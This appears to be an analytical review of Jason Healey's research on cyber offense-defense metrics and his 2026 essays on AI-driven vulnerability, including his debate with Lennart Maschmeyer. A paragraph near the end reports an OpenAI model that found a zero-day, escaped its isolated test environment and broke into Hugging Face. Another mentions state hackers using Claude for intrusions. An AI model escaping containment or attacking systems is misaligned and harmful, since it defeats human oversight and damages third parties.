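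In the July 2025 study, Healey and Tarang Jain, then a master's student at SIPA, applied this idea to figures that security companies already publish. Single figures are often ambiguous. Google counted 97 zero-days used in attacks in 2023, over 50 percent more than in 2022. The increase could mean that attackers were getting stronger, or that better patching was forcing them to use up flaws that are expensive to find. Healey and Jain therefore asked what they would expect to see if defenders were gaining, and checked whether indicators from different sources supported the same conclusion. They grouped the indicators under threat, vulnerability and consequence.

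**Threat.** If defenders are gaining, attackers should need harder methods, and defenders should detect intruders sooner. The most striking change was in the time intruders go undetected, which fell from over 400 days in 2011 to about a dozen, according to Mandiant, Google's incident response business. Healey and Jain report that the fall holds even after controlling for ransomware. Healey had suspected in 2021 that ransomware explained much of the improvement, because ransomware gangs have to reveal themselves to get paid. Verizon's annual breach study also showed a drop of roughly 25 percent in breaches that depended on tricking a person.

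Mandiant calculates its figure from the intrusions it investigates, so the figure changes with the mix of cases. In Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), the median rose from 11 days to 14, largely because of espionage and North Korean operatives working under cover as IT staff. The median in each of those categories was 122 days. The data also exclude intrusions that nobody has discovered. The long-term fall is too large to dismiss, but we can learn little from it about the most patient spies.

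Changes in attackers' methods are harder to interpret. Healey and Jain consider a shift from stolen passwords to exploiting vulnerabilities good news, since it suggests that the easier method is becoming less effective. In the 2026 Verizon study, exploiting vulnerabilities became the most common way in for the first time in 19 years, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026). But Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026) notes that the median time to patch had grown by 11 days. Attackers may have switched because vulnerabilities had become easier to exploit, which would be bad news for defenders.

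The speed of exploitation has the same problem. The average time from a vulnerability's disclosure to its use in attacks fell from 63 days in 2018 to five in 2023. The study presented this as a possible sign that faster patching was putting attackers under pressure, though Healey now treats such speed as a danger. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) puts the latest average at minus seven days, meaning attackers routinely exploit vulnerabilities before a patch exists.

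**Vulnerability.** Software seemed to be getting safer. Veracode, which scans software for flaws, checks applications against the OWASP Top 10, a standard list of the most critical risks to web applications. The share with none of these flaws rose from 23 percent in 2010 to 32 percent in 2020 and 52 percent in 2025. Cobalt, which companies hire to test their defenses, found that the median time to fix serious vulnerabilities fell from 112 days in 2017 to 37 days.

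Companies that pay for such tests probably care more about security than most. According to the Cyentia Institute's *2026 State of Software Security* (2026), which uses Veracode's scans, 82 percent of organizations had flaws open for more than a year, up from 74 percent in 2025. Cyentia, a research firm, also supplied much of the evidence on losses in Healey and Jain's study. Healey and Jain rely on agreement between separate sources, so this overlap somewhat weakens their method.

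**Consequence.** The gains had not led to less harm. The main evidence is the Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study* (2025), which covers incidents from 2008 to 2024. Reported incidents rose from about 450 a quarter to about 3,000, and a typical firm's chance of having one in a given year almost quadrupled. The median loss per incident grew about 15-fold after inflation, from $190,000 to $2.9 million. Healey and Jain also found some better news, including a 35 percent fall in ransomware gangs' total revenue in 2024. They found no solid data on deaths.

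Losses per incident have probably grown a lot, but the 15-fold figure needs particular caution. Cyentia can count only incidents that become public, and most of its records include no loss figure. The $2.9 million is the end point of a trend line. The median for 2024 incidents in the same study is $950,000, which would make the increase about fivefold. A separate dataset drawn from media coverage gives $28.5 million for that year, since the press prefers large incidents. The trend also varies by type of victim and attack. Median ransomware losses rose 20-fold, while losses at retailers fell sharply.

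Insurers' data is more encouraging. Allianz Commercial's *Cyber security resilience 2025* (2025) found that the severity of claims fell by more than half in the first half of 2025, and credited larger companies' spending on security. According to Insurance Journal (2026), Chubb's large clients filed claims less often in 2025, while the average claim from mid-sized firms rose from about $619,000 to $759,000. These figures cover only insured firms, and only about a year.

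### Why less vulnerability has not meant less harm

Healey and Jain attribute this to pressure from defenders driving out the weakest attackers and leaving "fewer but fiercer predators". They may be right, but the study has little direct evidence for their explanation beyond early 2024 reports of ransomware gangs struggling to recruit and keep operating.

A simpler explanation is that the figures describe different groups. Veracode, Cobalt and Mandiant mostly see organizations that can pay for help, while Cyentia's incidents come from firms of every size. Cyentia found that the yearly chance of an incident had more than doubled for firms with under $1 billion in revenue but had fallen for those with over $100 billion, by a third or a half depending on the part of the study. If that explanation is right, the security one percent are pulling ahead and most others are not, which is close to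 what Healey argued in 2021.

Vendor data can show fairly well whether one company's customers are doing better than before. It cannot show what caused a change, or whether attackers or defenders have the advantage across the whole internet, because nobody draws a random sample of organizations or knows how many attacks fail. Healey and Jain accept much of this and describe their project as public policy rather than science. That is reasonable for spotting broad trends, but it allows an ambiguous indicator to be interpreted in whichever way fits the story.

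The security expert Bruce Schneier welcomed the study in *Measuring the Attack/Defense Balance* (2025), calling it the first framework for metrics on how defenders are doing collectively. Healey and Jain described it as the first of three phases, to be followed by a fuller catalog of indicators and then an annual report. Neither seems to have appeared by late 2026. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) still took a "current lack of reliable metrics for cybersecurity" as its starting point.

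## How Healey came to write on AI, 2017 to 2026

Healey's forecasts about AI go back at least to 2017, though he wrote then about supercomputers. In a passage for the New York Cyber Task Force, he warned that by 2025 or 2030 a supercomputer-driven attack might overwhelm every traditional defense, and that "only a supercomputer-driven defense could react in time." Such a defense would need central monitoring, which would give more power to large corporations and governments. Healey quoted the passage in his July 2026 essay and explained that he had been equating supercomputers with AI.

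The idea came from the Cyber Grand Challenge, a competition for machines that could hack and defend on their own, run by DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. A system called Mayhem won. Healey's essay places the competition "a dozen years ago" and links Mayhem to 2014. DARPA started the competition around then, but the final was in August 2016. The 2014 date seems to be from a separate test, in which Mayhem found nearly 14,000 vulnerabilities in Debian, a popular version of Linux, and identified 250 of them as new.

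The forecast was about right on timing but less accurate about who would have the technology. Mayhem needed a dedicated team and a specialized supercomputer, whereas by 2026 people could rent comparable abilities from AI companies.

### Early tables and a case for AI in compliance

In *The impact of artificial intelligence on cyber offence and defence* (October 2023), Healey listed twelve ways AI might radically improve defense and fifteen ways it might improve offense. He sorted the defensive gains by the five functions of a US government framework (identify, protect, detect, respond and recover) and the offensive ones by the steps of an intrusion. His examples for defense included automatic patching, fewer false alarms and faster rebuilding of damaged systems, while those for offense included phishing e-mails that mimic an executive's style and malware that can act without instructions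 from its operators.

The attackers' list is longer, but that means little because the entries aren't weighted. It matters more that both tables include the ability to find software vulnerabilities at speed and scale. Defenders benefit fully from this ability only if they also get automatic patching. Much of Healey's argument in 2026 is that the ability to find vulnerabilities arrived before automatic patching did.

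Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University attempted a fuller assessment in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025). He collected nine arguments that attackers have the advantage and nine that defenders do, and added 48 propositions about the character of cyber conflict that Healey, Jervis and Divyam Nandrajog had gathered in a separate paper. For each one, he asked what would change as AI advanced. Defenders can observe their own networks, for example, but they also have more bureaucracy than attackers and must keep their systems running. Lohn identified 44 likely effects of AI and concluded that there was no single answer on whether it would favor offense or defense. He called the individual assessments preliminary. His conclusion doesn't rule out Healey's, which concerns one mechanism over the next few years, but it gives good reason not to extend Healey's argument to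 all of cyber conflict.

Healey turned to a more practical use of AI in *New Innovations for Agility in Cyber Regulation and Compliance* (January 2026). Regulators face a trade-off between precise rules and flexible ones. A rule that gives pipeline operators 15 days to patch critical vulnerabilities is easy to check but too rigid. The Pentagon once told contractors to fix flaws "in a timely manner", which left them unsure how quickly they had to act. Financial firms had also told the White House that their senior security officers spent 30 percent to more than 50 percent of their time on compliance.

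Healey proposed using AI to automate routine compliance work, along with machine-readable security policies. He also wanted regulators to encourage capable companies to test their own defenses continuously. He named two firms that sell such testing, Pentera and Praetorian, and disclosed that he serves on Praetorian's advisory board. That role is relevant to his recommendation on testing, since rules that reward continuous testing would enlarge Praetorian's market. His argument about compliance work does not depend on it.

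He returned to the subject that November with Benjamin Pearl, a Columbia graduate student, in *AI Can (Mostly) Solve Cyber Regulatory Harmonization and Efficiency* (Healey and Pearl, 2026). They argue that AI can cut the "harmonization tax", their term for the cost of complying with duplicative or conflicting rules. Most of the savings do not require the most advanced models. This optimism is compatible with his pessimism about patching, because a mistake in a draft report is much easier to correct than a patch that stops a hospital's computers.

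### The return of vulnerability

Healey published his two main essays on AI in June and July 2026. Both respond to scholars who see cyber conflict mainly as a contest of deception, in which intruders try to get in and stay hidden by fooling people or systems.

The June essay reviews *Age of Deception* (2025) by the political scientist Jon Lindsay. Lindsay treats cyber operations as "secret statecraft", a new form of an old contest between spies. He argues that technology can help intruders deceive and help defenders expose them, so it gives neither side a general advantage. He doubts that AI will change this. His four cases are Bletchley Park in the Second World War, Stuxnet, Russia's interference in the 2016 US election, and Chinese cyber power.

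Healey finds the theory convincing for intelligence agencies pursuing well-defended targets, but not for cybersecurity as a whole. All four cases involve high-end intelligence forces. Ransomware gangs, by contrast, extorted $602 million from about 1,800 victims in 2021 by attacking whoever would pay. He also argues that even if AI eventually helps both sides equally, a few agile attackers will probably adopt it sooner than many slow defenders, and that any such lag favors offense.

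In the July essay, Healey expands this into a short history. In the worm years, vulnerability mattered far more than deception, because attackers could do enormous damage without hiding. Deception became more important once Microsoft had improved its software, a security industry had built layered defenses, and professional criminals and spies had stepped up their operations. But vulnerability still determined how many victims an attack could reach. His example is Hafnium, a Chinese-linked group that broke into tens of thousands of machines with almost no deception. The US Justice Department had to get an unprecedented court order to enter victims' computers and remove the malware.

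Healey expects AI to make vulnerability dominant again. He cites Anthropic's finding that one of its models, Mythos Preview, took a few hours to turn known vulnerabilities into eight distinct exploits, or working methods of attack, for well under $20,000. He says such models have made Mayhem's powers available to everyone. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) notes that Mythos Preview had only a limited release, so his claim was too strong for that model. Organizations take 243 days on average to patch a vulnerability, and Healey expects patching to remain harder than finding flaws.

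AI can also help defenders, but Healey thinks it will first protect the security one percent and the clients of a few large AI companies and platforms. He calls this protection an "AI-cyberdefense umbrella". Industrial control systems, medical devices, satellites, weapons and home routers mostly fall outside it. If the best defenses need data from the whole planet, only the largest companies can provide them. Other countries would then have to entrust their security to American or Chinese firms, if they could afford to. Healey thinks Europe might be large and cohesive enough to build its own umbrella.

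Healey warns that politics could also take the protection away. He cites an episode in June, when government action took two of America's most capable AI models, Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offline worldwide for 18 days. Martijn Rasser describes the episode in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026).

Others shared his premise. Otto (2026), in *Security leaders say the next two years are going to be 'insane'*, had already reported in March that three prominent security experts thought AI was finding flaws faster than anyone could fix them. Concern about concentrated power was also spreading. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) blamed much of that concentration on export controls and restricted releases. Healey puts more weight on the economics of defense, where bigger providers have better data.

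His advice does not fully address this problem. He wants defenders to prepare a new architecture that depends as little as possible on governments, because bureaucracies are slow. But this could leave defenders even more dependent on the AI companies whose power worries him.

### The debate with Maschmeyer

Healey had been arguing with Lennart Maschmeyer, a cybersecurity scholar now at Georgia Tech, since 2022. Maschmeyer's theory of the "subversive trilemma" holds that a secret operation that gains speed, intensity or control usually loses some of the other two. Healey objected that secrecy was a fourth constraint, and that one-to-multitude attacks and new technologies such as AI might change the trade-offs. Maschmeyer's reply, *The Subversive Trilemma in Cyber Conflict and Beyond* (2022), accepted that technology might alter them but doubted that it would remove them. He argued that larger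 attacks are harder to control and asked what a state would gain by shutting down the internet.

Maschmeyer mainly asks whether an attack would serve a state's purposes. This is a good question about states, but teenagers wrote several of the major worms without any strategic goal. Healey asks how much harm all attackers could do, and much of the later disagreement comes from this difference.

In *The AI Revolution in Cyber Conflict* (April 2026), Maschmeyer argued that AI should help defenders more than attackers, because it is good at the detection defenders need and bad at the deception attackers need. He thought AI lets attackers do more with less effort but does not make them much better at reliably reaching a chosen target and achieving their aim unseen. Large organizations have the most data for AI to analyze, so he expects the defenders' advantage to be greatest where the stakes are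 highest. He tested the theory on three recent cases.

| Case | What AI did | Maschmeyer's interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Xbow, 2025 | Topped a ranking of hackers after submitting nearly 1,000 vulnerabilities | Many of the flaws were basic |
| Chinese state hackers using Anthropic's Claude, 2025 | Did 80 to 90 percent of the work against about 30 targets | Most attempts failed, and the tools were easy to detect |
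| Breach of the Mexican government, 2026 | Helped a small group steal 150 gigabytes of data | It took over 1,000 prompts, and human hackers had recently stolen 15 times as much |

These cases support his claim about difficult espionage but do little to weaken Healey's. An AI that finds basic flaws in bulk is well suited to mass attacks. A ransomware gang that can try thousands of targets could do very well with an AI that breaks into only a few of every 30, even though that rate is poor for a spy who needs one particular target.

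Maschmeyer says his forecast holds only if both sides keep adopting AI, organizations patch the vulnerabilities AI finds, and AI does not move to a fundamentally different kind of model. Healey expects organizations to fall short on patching for years. The two therefore disagree more about whether organizations will change their habits than about what AI can do.

Maschmeyer's claim that AI lacks originality has held up less well. In July 2026, an OpenAI model found a zero-day in its isolated test environment, got out and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Maschmeyer responded in the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict*, arguing that the model's 17,600 actions in four days had given it away and that Hugging Face had used AI to detect it almost instantly. Such conspicuous activity would ruin most spying operations, but the model still got in, using a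 flaw it had found without human help.

The aftermath partly supports Healey's concern about dependence. Hugging Face tried to analyze the attack with Anthropic's models, but the models' built-in safeguards blocked the work. It was able to use Chinese models instead because their developers had released them for download.

By then Maschmeyer expected a short-term opportunity for attackers and a long-term advantage for defenders, which is close to Healey's forecast. Healey accepts that even with AI, attackers will struggle to stay inside a determined defender's network and steal precise information. Both expect smaller organizations to suffer most. They still differ on how bad the transition will be, and neither estimates its length precisely enough to check.

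### How large is the gap between attack and patch?

Healey's case depends heavily on how quickly attackers exploit new vulnerabilities. He gives three sets of figures for the time between disclosure and exploitation.

| Publication | Earlier figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| Healey and Jain, July 2025 | 63 days in 2018 | 5 days in 2023 |
| Healey, June 2026 | 2.3 years in 2018 | 2.6 days in 2026 |
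| Healey, July 2026 | 10 months "five years ago" | 3 hours |

The two figures for 2018 differ about thirteenfold, so they cannot be measuring the same thing. The latest figure also fell from 2.6 days to three hours between essays published less than six weeks apart. The figures probably come from different data or different kinds of average, since attackers almost certainly did not become twenty times faster in that time. For example, a few flaws that attackers first exploit after many years can raise a mean enormously. All three sets of figures show a steep fall, as do Mandiant's, so the trend is much more certain than any one number.

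Comparing three hours with 243 days also exaggerates the danger, because the first figure is for the earliest confirmed attack on anyone, while the second is an average across organizations. By the June essay's figures, attackers had exploited only about 14,000 of 237,687 known vulnerabilities, or 6 percent. Companies also fix dangerous flaws sooner, and the 2025 study cited a median of 37 days for serious ones. Healey's conclusion still holds, since 37 days is far too slow if attacks begin within days. AI could also raise the 6 percent by making exploits easier to write.

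Healey has changed his interpretation as well as his figures. He and Jain had tentatively attributed attackers' speed to pressure from faster patching. In 2026 he treats that speed as a danger, without explaining the change. The newer interpretation fits his evidence better. According to the June essay, average patching time had barely improved, from 252 to 243 days, so faster patching cannot explain much of the attackers' speed.

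The comparison with worms is the weaker part of the argument. SQL Slammer spread through a single flaw that its targets shared. Thousands of different flaws in different programs would give attackers many openings, but not necessarily one that works everywhere. AI might overcome this by choosing a suitable exploit for each machine, though Healey doesn't make that case. His evidence better supports a wave of ransomware and other mass intrusions than another worm like Slammer.

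### Events since July 2026

Experts remained divided after the July essay. CBS News' *OpenAI, Anthropic, tech leaders warn of "limited window"* covered an open letter in which more than 100 signatories said AI-enabled attacks could soon put hospitals and companies at risk. In September, Johnson's *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (2026) cited experts who thought established security controls and policies could largely contain the threat. In October, Jones's *US cyber resilience, oversight tested in series of attacks* (2026) reported on attacks against key industrial sites, which Healey had placed outside the umbrella. Such sites were already vulnerable before AI, so the attacks are weak evidence of AI's effect.

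The most visible disruptions came in November and were outages, not attacks. A Microsoft outage began on Thursday 12 November and lasted about 24 hours. The next day, communications problems led US aviation authorities to halt flights nationwide for over four hours. United Airlines, Chase Bank and an internal network at the National Security Agency had trouble the following week. *Tech outages are "gentle" compared to what could come* (Backus, 2026) reports that the director of national intelligence told Congress these were separate outages associated with "maintenance and technical changes."

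The Council on Foreign Relations' *Is AI Breaking the Internet?*, from December 2026, goes further and says that efforts to patch vulnerabilities found by AI appear to have caused the outages. This explanation is plausible, but the official statement did not mention AI. If it is correct, the outages support Healey's point that patching is harder than finding flaws, but they also show large organizations repairing flaws before attackers could use them, which is more hopeful than his essay.

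The Council on Foreign Relations also notes that ransomware and other destructive attacks had recently fallen by some measures. This is the best evidence so far against Healey's forecast, though a few months is too short a time to settle it. Very serious incidents still occurred. In October, for example, North Korean hackers stole more than $6 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Binance, but that was a single target, and Healey had predicted attacks on many victims at once.

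Healey's comment on the Microsoft outage was about concentration: "We have traded lots of small, localized failures for fewer, much larger global blackouts." Columbia SIPA attributes the remark to Newsweek. In Britain, Breese (2026) found in *Microsoft Outage Raises Questions Over UK Control of Critical Digital Infrastructure* that almost all National Health Service trusts had lost e-mail and that some operations had to be canceled. Dependence on one American company can evidently harm a country even without an attack, which makes Healey's concern about outsourcing national defense more concrete.

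Healey does not seem to have published on AI risks beyond cybersecurity, such as people losing control of advanced systems or using them to make biological weapons. He comes closest to a broader view in the July essay, where he raises a concern about corporate power, and near the end of the June review, where he asks whether deception will still work as it has for centuries when most of the participants are "nonhuman intelligences". He does not try to answer that question. His other recent work includes *Why Report Cyber Incidents Anyway?* (Healey, 2026), on what governments need to learn from victims of attacks.
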